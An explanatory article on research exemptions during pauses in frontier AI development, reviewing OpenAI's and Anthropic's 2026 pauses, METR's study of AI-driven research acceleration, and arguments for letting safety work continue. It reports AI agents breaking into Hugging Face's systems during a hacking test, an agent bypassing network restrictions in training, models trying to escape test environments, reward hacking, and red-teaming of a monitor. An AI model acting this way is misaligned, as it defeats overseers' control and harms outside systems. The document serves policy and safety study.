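# Exempting alignment and safety research from a pause in AI development

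## Pauses, internal use and research automation

A pause in AI development is a stop or delay in training, releasing or using more capable models. A company may pause voluntarily, or a government may require it to. Proposals for a pause mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. In 2026 two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each halted parts of their work, which made the details of a pause a practical matter.

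One detail of a pause is what a developer's own staff may do with its most capable models while the pause lasts. A research exemption lets named kinds of research with a model continue while other work on it stops. The usual candidate is safety research, meaning work on alignment, evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring and security. Some people think the purpose of a pause is to make time for this work. Others think that nobody can police the exemption, and that capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, will continue under the name of safety.

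### What a pause can stop

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". In reinforcement learning, the second stage, developers give the pre-trained model tasks such as fixing a faulty program, score each attempt, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can apply many rounds of reinforcement learning to one pre-trained model.

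Release gives customers access to a trained model. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, including for research, and it can begin long before release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them by early November. By then, its staff were already reporting how much faster the best internal model made them.

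A pause can stop any of these four activities while the others continue. A developer that stops pre-training can still improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, and if it stops that too, it can still release finished models. If it holds back a release, which is the step outsiders notice, its engineers can still use the model internally. A pause can also restrict only internal use. For example, the waiting period that Anthropic adopted on 30 November 2026 keeps a new model out of capability research for 14 days after training. Readers of a pause announcement therefore need to know which activity the developer has stopped, and for which models.

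### The self-improvement loop

Internal use matters more than it might seem because frontier models now help AI company staff write training code, design and run experiments, build tasks for reinforcement learning and work out why a run has gone wrong. A more capable model helps more with this work, which goes into the next model, and that model helps to build its successor. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case, as The Indian Express does when it applies it to a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Here it covers the loop at any stage, including when people direct the research and models speed it up.

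If each advance takes more research effort than the last, and AI supplies only part of that effort, progress settles at a somewhat higher rate instead of continuing to accelerate. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments would have the same effect. If AI supplies most of the effort and nothing else is scarce, each advance comes sooner than the last.

Customers play no direct part in the loop. Their payments help to buy computing power, but a developer with enough money could run the loop for a long time on models that nobody outside has seen. A pause on release alone would not stop it, and would deprive outsiders of their main evidence of how fast it is moving. *Updates*, the list of posts by METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, includes a January 2025 post on why testing models before public deployment is not an adequate way to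 manage their risks. A year later, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a danger that arises entirely before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment in the AI agents that work inside these companies, and the chance that such agents end up running outside their developers' control.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the loop going. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October ahead of its first public sale of shares. He concludes that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz is not a neutral reader, since he thinks this course would probably end in catastrophe. Still, a company that believes its survival depends on closing the loop has little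 reason to set tight limits on internal use.

### The research that an exemption would cover

Three kinds of safety research come up most often in arguments about exemptions, and each needs the model in a different way.

Alignment research aims to make models do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. In one experiment, researchers train a strong model on a much weaker model's answers and measure how much of its full ability the strong model still shows. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, who will someday have to direct systems that know more than they do. Researchers can do some of this work on older models, though they may then miss problems that appear only in the newest. Alignment researchers also use frontier models as assistants for coding and experiments, which speeds up their work as it does everyone else's in the company.

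Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it tends to behave. METR independently evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, before its deployment and published a summary on 22 September 2026. Evaluation requires running the model, so a pause that barred all use of a new model would prevent its developer from learning its capabilities and tendencies.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone hostile does. In October 2026 METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. Safety research also has to study internal use, as this exercise did.

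### Thresholds for research automation

A research-automation threshold is a stated level at which AI does, or greatly speeds up, the research that produces the next AI models. Developers put such levels into their safety policies and tie further safeguards or reporting to them. The threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Such a threshold is harder to apply than one for hacking ability, because no single test can show whether it has been met. Someone has to estimate how quickly the company's research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

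Anthropic addressed the risks of automated research in a February 2026 report. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also said the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

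In July Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, separately estimated how much coding agents raise researchers' output. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so the gain in research must be smaller. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old and applied several standard economic models. Under every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He labelled this his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

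Anthropic's own estimate in mid-August was lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company wrote in its next risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI has described "strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. That target is for a more autonomous system and does not measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research today.

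### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether progress there had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes the report at length and shows that METR had unusual access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal staff surveys, counts of code changes and records of spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it judged too sensitive.

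METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The firmest number behind the estimate is that, since October 2025, the company's models have gained 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index does not measure how much time any team saved.

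Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer internal models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, Infobae reports, again with a great deal of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives roughly 1.2 and 2.1 times. This arithmetic on METR's figures assumes that the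 effects of separate causes add up, which they may not. Still, it shows that the evidence that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it would without AI is weaker than the evidence that it is moving twice as fast as last year.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. Interviewees told METR that AI still mainly assists people, and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions, though these may soon matter more. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it had no confidence in this finding.

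Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although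 they do give it model access and usage credits. METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration.

Sceptics see a period of fast progress on one company's index, which could have several causes. Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period or spending unusually heavily on compute, while Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credited recent acceleration across the field to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Eric Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* adds that methods, data and the organisation of research may have changed at the same time as the use of AI.

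METR's finding on compute counts against one of these explanations. A low starting point remains possible, and METR listed it among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, in the text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. It also listed reasons for an underestimate, including that the index has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects. For a pause, the cause of the speed-up matters more than the exact rate. Limits on internal use would slow a developer down considerably if AI use drives most of the speed-up, but would achieve less if better methods or a low starting point explain it.

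Opinions differ on whether Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi, thought it had, based on reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy rather than on her own investigation. In the amended share prospectus it filed in early November, Anthropic told investors only that it might imminently meet the definition. Companies list remote risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "might" is weak evidence. But "imminently" is a strong word to use with investors, and only three months earlier the company had not believed that AI was doubling its research speed.

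A developer in that position cannot switch the model off for all its staff, because evaluators and red-teamers need to run it and alignment researchers want to use it in their work. But if the developer leaves access unchanged, staff will keep using the model to build the next one. The pause rules therefore need to specify who may still use the model once a developer reaches the threshold, and for what.

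## What the pauses of 2026 left running

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed the main pauses of 2026 on themselves. Each company chose what to stop, what to keep running and when to start again. The US government seems to have had little part in these decisions. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says only that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay a new model.

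An episode in July shows what a developer can learn from internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to build new evaluations. This pause did cover the company's own staff, but only after their use of the model had exposed the problem.

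### OpenAI in August

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first restricted inference (running trained models). According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one to decide whether each could safely resume.

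OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had long regarded frontier reinforcement learning and internal deployment as its riskiest workloads, because both can give a very capable model tools and access to sensitive systems. The pause did not cover internal deployment. The phrase "intended for deployment" also seems to exclude any model that OpenAI trained only for its own research, and the announcement did not limit pre-training.

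OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations, which it said would help it assess how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before the large run. So some training continued because OpenAI counted it as safety work. These runs presumably also taught its researchers something about how to do the large one.

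Stricter rules applied to Astra, the model whose release OpenAI had delayed. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safety thresholds. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra, and a significant number of workloads stopped until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment workloads.

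This is the closest that OpenAI came in August to a research exemption. Unlike the usual proposal, it gave safety researchers priority but held them to the same security standard as everyone else. OpenAI also required monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, used tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

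OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the main pause ended on 28 August, when the company restarted the large run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI wrote the requirements itself and judged that it had met them.

### Anthropic over the summer

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its own work for several weeks. It gave no exact dates, but the pause was probably under way when Axios published its report, since it came after incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported on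 30 July and 4 August, and most of the work had resumed by 31 August.

The incidents had happened during safety testing, so Anthropic halted outside organisations' hacking evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly halted its own. These evaluations are unusually risky because testers run the model without its normal safeguards to measure its full ability, the tasks favour a model that persists and looks for ways around obstacles, and testers repeat the tasks many thousands of times. An exemption for all evaluation would have let the most dangerous work continue.

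Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings for training tasks. Nolan (2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's own account. Anthropic did not announce a halt to all training or any limit on what its staff could use frontier models for. It extended its monitoring to most other internal work by AI agents, but that monitoring reviews activity after the fact.

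Anthropic used pre-release models for part of the repair. It had them try to escape from its own isolated test environments so that engineers could find and fix the weaknesses. It also built a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. A general ban on running the pre-release models would have prevented the escape tests.

Anthropic resumed the work in stages, as it met a condition for each part. Internal hacking evaluations restarted with the classifier and stronger isolation. External ones restarted under practices that Anthropic asked its testing partners to adopt, such as checking before each run that the environment has no internet access. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for a new version of the classifier.

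Anthropic had begun a narrower stop in April, freezing all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system for managing them. They found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and reinstated the affected environments only after fixing them. A company can keep training during a freeze on changes, and this one gave staff time to catch up on reviews after new environments had overwhelmed the process.

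### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "pacing" AI did not mean stopping it. He said the company now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expected to make a model meaningfully more capable (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI stopped far more than it had in August.

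After an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India quotes the statement in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was the broadest pause either company announced in 2026, and its wording contains no exemption for safety research.

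The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of these models. If it also applies to training and evaluation, pre-training could continue, because a model in pre-training only predicts text. Either way, staff could still question the most capable models without giving them tools, use less capable models as before, and study records of past runs. Alignment researchers could have done a fair amount of work this way, but they could not have had a top model write and run code for them.

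The pause would have hindered some safety research, because such research can require the activities that OpenAI stopped. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, to find out what it would learn. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A second AI model produced the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. The work still required a training run and an evaluation, and a broad definition of tool use might include simulated tools.

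The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By 30 November, the company was describing the pause in the past tense. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay in which OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. The past tense suggests that at least most of the pause is over, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end date or said which conditions it met.

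### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's second set of measures on 30 November. According to the company, they did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and argues for slowing down instead. The measures therefore delay particular activities and leave most of the company's research running.

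Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Small-scale internal research and development continued (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Pre-training researchers can learn a lot from small runs, so Anthropic may be better prepared for the delayed run than it would have been in November.

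Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more skeptical, noting that Anthropic had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month and that it released new models on 9 November. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The releases do show that a company can put off its next model while its current products stay on schedule.

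Anthropic also held back finished models. It paused general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The word "full" suggests that some staff could use that model earlier.

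The 14-day waiting period is the only one of these measures that restricts internal use according to its purpose. Mynavi News sets out its terms:

- The rule covers models that raise the highest level of performance, so a cheaper or weaker new model does not trigger it.
- The 14 days start when training ends.
- During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable.
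- Staff may use the model for safety and security research throughout, provided that Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

Under the last condition, safety researchers do not automatically get the model on the first day. Anthropic must clear it first and decides what clearance requires. Capability researchers can meanwhile keep using the previous model, so their work continues at its existing speed for two weeks.

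Anthropic calls the exempt work safety and security research, but the rule seems to permit more than that. As reported, it forbids only use for capability research, so other uses, such as ordinary product engineering, can continue. A rule that banned all use except for safety research would be considerably stricter. It would forbid work of uncertain purpose, such as building a general tool for running experiments, unless someone classed it as safety research, whereas Anthropic's rule would allow the same work unless someone classed it as capability research. Under either rule, Anthropic decides how to class the work, and outsiders have little means of checking.

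Anthropic describes the rule as a trial. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports that the company plans to test it, so on 30 November the rule was still a plan, not an established practice. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time. He thinks even a short wait stops a new model from working on its successor straight away, and Mynavi News reports that he also wants to give human researchers time to study the new model.

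### The waiting period that Amodei wants in law

Amodei asks legislators to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible government agency could extend. Companies developing AI at or near the frontier would have to wait each time they train a substantially more capable model. Like Anthropic's rule, the law would restrict using the new model to improve the next generation, so it would not cover safety research.

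A company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose much of a lead that lasts only a few months, which may be why Anthropic has chosen 14 days for itself. A law would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered. It would not cover developers in other countries, and Amodei pairs his proposals with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Two of his other proposals could affect safety research. He wants the authorities to be able to block internal training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and to block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An order to stop using a model internally would also stop safety research with it, unless the order made an exception. He also wants mandatory risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally.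 Both assessments would come before the waiting period could do any good, and the second would require running the model.

### How OpenAI's proposal differs

OpenAI published its essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as confidence in alignment methods grows. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should mainly be whether people can still monitor the models (The Free Press Journal).

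OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, for locating the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. A developer can measure it after pre-training, before the model has learned to use tools or do long tasks. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more useful without changing its perplexity much, so developers would need the other evaluations to detect those gains.

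Anthropic's rule lets a developer build a more capable model but makes it wait before using that model to build another. OpenAI's proposal bars a developer from passing a threshold until it has shown that its safeguards are ready. As summarised, the proposal sets no waiting period and does not distinguish internal use for safety research from internal use for capability research. Below a threshold, a developer could use its best model to improve the next one without delay. At a threshold, safety researchers would have to use models below it to show that the safeguards were ready, because the more capable model would not exist yet.

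The difference is a little surprising, because OpenAI's leaders also worry about recursive self-improvement. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, strongly object to gradually handing control to AI. OpenAI would limit what recursive self-improvement produces, while Amodei would slow each step of the process.

### People and computing power moved to safety

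When a developer stops work, it has to reassign the staff and machines this frees. Anthropic began doing so in April, before its summer incidents. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped building most new features. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

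A second transfer reached further into the teams that build models. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to safety-related work, and more than 100 others were due to follow (Mynavi News). The Straits Times reports that the delay in pre-training helped the company make the move, and also find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Business Today, Brockman said that OpenAI had put 25% of its production engineering projects on hold for a security sprint, in which the engineers used AI models to secure its systems.

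These figures measure effort in security more than in alignment. Securing a server and understanding why a model deceives its users are both broadly safety research, but progress on the first is little evidence of progress on the second. The companies have also disclosed much less about computing power than about people. OpenAI's 20% is the overhead of monitoring work that continues. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive training and inference to run on tightly restricted clusters, which protects the models but does not show how much computing power alignment researchers received while larger runs were on hold.

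The table sets out the pauses side by side. In every row the company itself decided both when to stop and when to resume.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer; many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations; safety and alignment work moved first to the secure environments | Large run restarted on 28 August under new requirements; some small experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
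| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations; internal ones briefly; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | Other training; internal use, with wider monitoring; attempts by pre-release models to escape Anthropic's test environments | In stages, under new safeguards; some environments still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No published list; the wording leaves room for use without tools and for less capable models | Apparently over by 30 November; no end date found |
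| Anthropic, pre-training delay | Pre-training of the next frontier model, from November to January at the earliest | Small-scale research and development; sales of existing models | Still in force on 30 November; Anthropic may extend it |
| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Capability research with each new model that advances the frontier | Safety and security research with that model, once cleared; all research with older models | After 14 days for each model; Anthropic may lengthen the period |

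## The case for exempting safety research

Anthropic's 14-day rule gives safety researchers a new model before capability researchers. The argument for treating safety research this way has five steps:

1. Researchers need time to learn how to align a model before anyone builds a much more capable one.
2. They learn most from the most capable models, because some problems appear only there.
3. Those models are also the best research workers, and there are too few human alignment researchers to manage without them.
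4. A pause that shuts the models off to everyone therefore wastes much of the time it buys.
5. So developers should stop making models more capable as they approach a dangerous level, and put AI labour into safety until it is safe to continue.

In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith comes closest to making the whole argument. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Other writers have made parts of the argument, sometimes for a different purpose.

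The claim about study supports a much narrower exemption than the claim about labour. A small team can study a model with a modest amount of computing power, whereas using the model as a workforce means running it on a large scale inside the company, on work that looks much like other AI research.

### The value of time

Carlsmith starts from the premise that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. If they have too little, people could lose control of the systems they build, and he thinks everyone could die as a result. AI could do most of the alignment work, but how long it had would still matter.

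In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, in a passage that The Indian Express quotes. His condition was that developers use the time to advance alignment.

Delay also does harm, and Carlsmith weighs it with a simple method adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, at about 0.1%. The method assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, which is generous to the case for going faster. A year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by about 1 percentage point, counting only people alive today, or about 0.1 points, counting the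 whole future of humanity. Carlsmith thinks at least the first few years would easily meet this standard.

In this calculation, how fast the risk falls matters much more than its starting level. If a pause stops safety research along with everything else, the risk will fall more slowly, perhaps too slowly to justify the delay. Carlsmith does not use the calculation to argue for an exemption, but it is one of the better reasons for one.

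### Models as objects of study

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues for doing alignment research on the newest models. People rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so alignment researchers have to observe how a model misbehaves, try to correct it and check whether the correction worked. The pause proposals of 2023 would have stopped new models at about the level of GPT-4, leaving researchers to test their ideas on models that Belrose thought they could already align pretty well.

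Belrose thought the years before 2020 showed what would happen. Until GPT-3 appeared that year, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked on theory and small experiments, which she thought achieved very little and left misleading ideas behind. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the books she criticised, got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. The field was also very small before 2020, so a lack of models is probably not the only reason for its slow progress.

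Belrose argued against any pause, and an exemption answers only part of her objection. Researchers could keep testing their ideas on the best existing model, but they would have no better model in which to find new problems. She also called alignment and capability research "almost inseparable" and doubted that one could flourish while the other was on hold.

Later events support her claim that new models bring new problems, but not her optimism. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. Three years later, OpenAI's long-task model failed in ways that nobody could have found by studying a 2023 chatbot.

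It is less clear how much researchers would lose from a short delay. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, safety researchers have plenty to do with models already in use while they wait for a new one to be cleared. The loss would grow with the length of the delay and be largest for work on whatever is new about the paused model.

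### The surgical pause

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reviews a debate about pausing AI and sorts the positions into types. The organisers had found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause starting immediately. Most people thought such a pause would change little, since AI companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. A "surgical pause" is meant to achieve more through the choice of when to stop and for how long.

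Alignment research goes better with more advanced models, so the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. How long the pause should last depends on the lead over less careful developers. If Western companies were on the verge of building dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last slightly less than two years, to give alignment researchers as much time as possible without giving up the lead.

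Waiting to pause until models are nearly dangerous makes sense only if researchers can use those models during the pause. A developer that barred researchers from using them would have taken on the risk of building them without getting the benefit for safety research.

Alexander admits that the plan has an obvious problem, since perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Its supporters suggest estimating both very conservatively. He describes it as more a plea to be strategic than a worked-out plan.

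A leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But leads among American developers are short, so the pause would last a few months at most.

An international agreement could allow a longer pause, though Carlsmith doubts that it could last for decades. Governments can monitor large data centres far more easily than research on better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need just over two years to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because fewer people would be working on capability with less computing power,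 or AI might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years.

He prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability to a single pause in which researchers solve alignment and development then resumes as before. To continue past each level, a developer would have to meet standards that are realistically achievable. An exemption in such a system would be permanent, since safety researchers would need access to each new model.

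### Models as research workers

If a pause can last only months or a few years, the amount of alignment work done during it depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. In July 2023, OpenAI had a plan to automate alignment research. Its alignment methods relied on human supervision, and it did not expect people to be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step.

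Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment effort with the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained it in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The target date was mid-2027. OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, but did not keep that promise.

OpenAI's plan did not depend on a pause, but Carlsmith connects the two. He thinks the key goal of restraining development is to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Any system of restraint must then provide enough computing power to run the AI researchers and let them use sufficiently capable models, which goes well beyond letting a few people examine the paused model. He has also written about "AI for AI safety", the wider idea of using AI labour to make AI development safer. AI might help with restraint itself, for example by improving the monitoring of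 computing power, though he thinks restraint is more of a political problem and so harder to automate.

The plan is partly circular, because people need to trust an AI researcher before they can rely on it to make other AI trustworthy. OpenAI listed aligning the first automated researcher as a separate task, and Carlsmith says that any AI labour used for safety must itself be suitably safe. Its supporters hope that a model can be safe enough to do useful research under supervision long before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), some people think recursive self-improvement could produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many AI safety experts fear the process.

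Some advocates of a pause would not use the time for this work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people cannot solve alignment at their current level of intelligence, and would first find ways to make them more intelligent. A pause for that purpose would have little need for a research exemption. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last. His preference for having AIs do the research therefore depends partly on how long he thinks governments can sustain a pause, and partly on the premise that AI can do useful alignment research.

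### Fixing known failures

Researchers tested that premise several times in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic found that the agents outperformed human researchers.

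In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the broadest test, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents tried to retrain a small, openly available model to reduce each of ten failures: sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a goal is measured) and concealing uncertainty.

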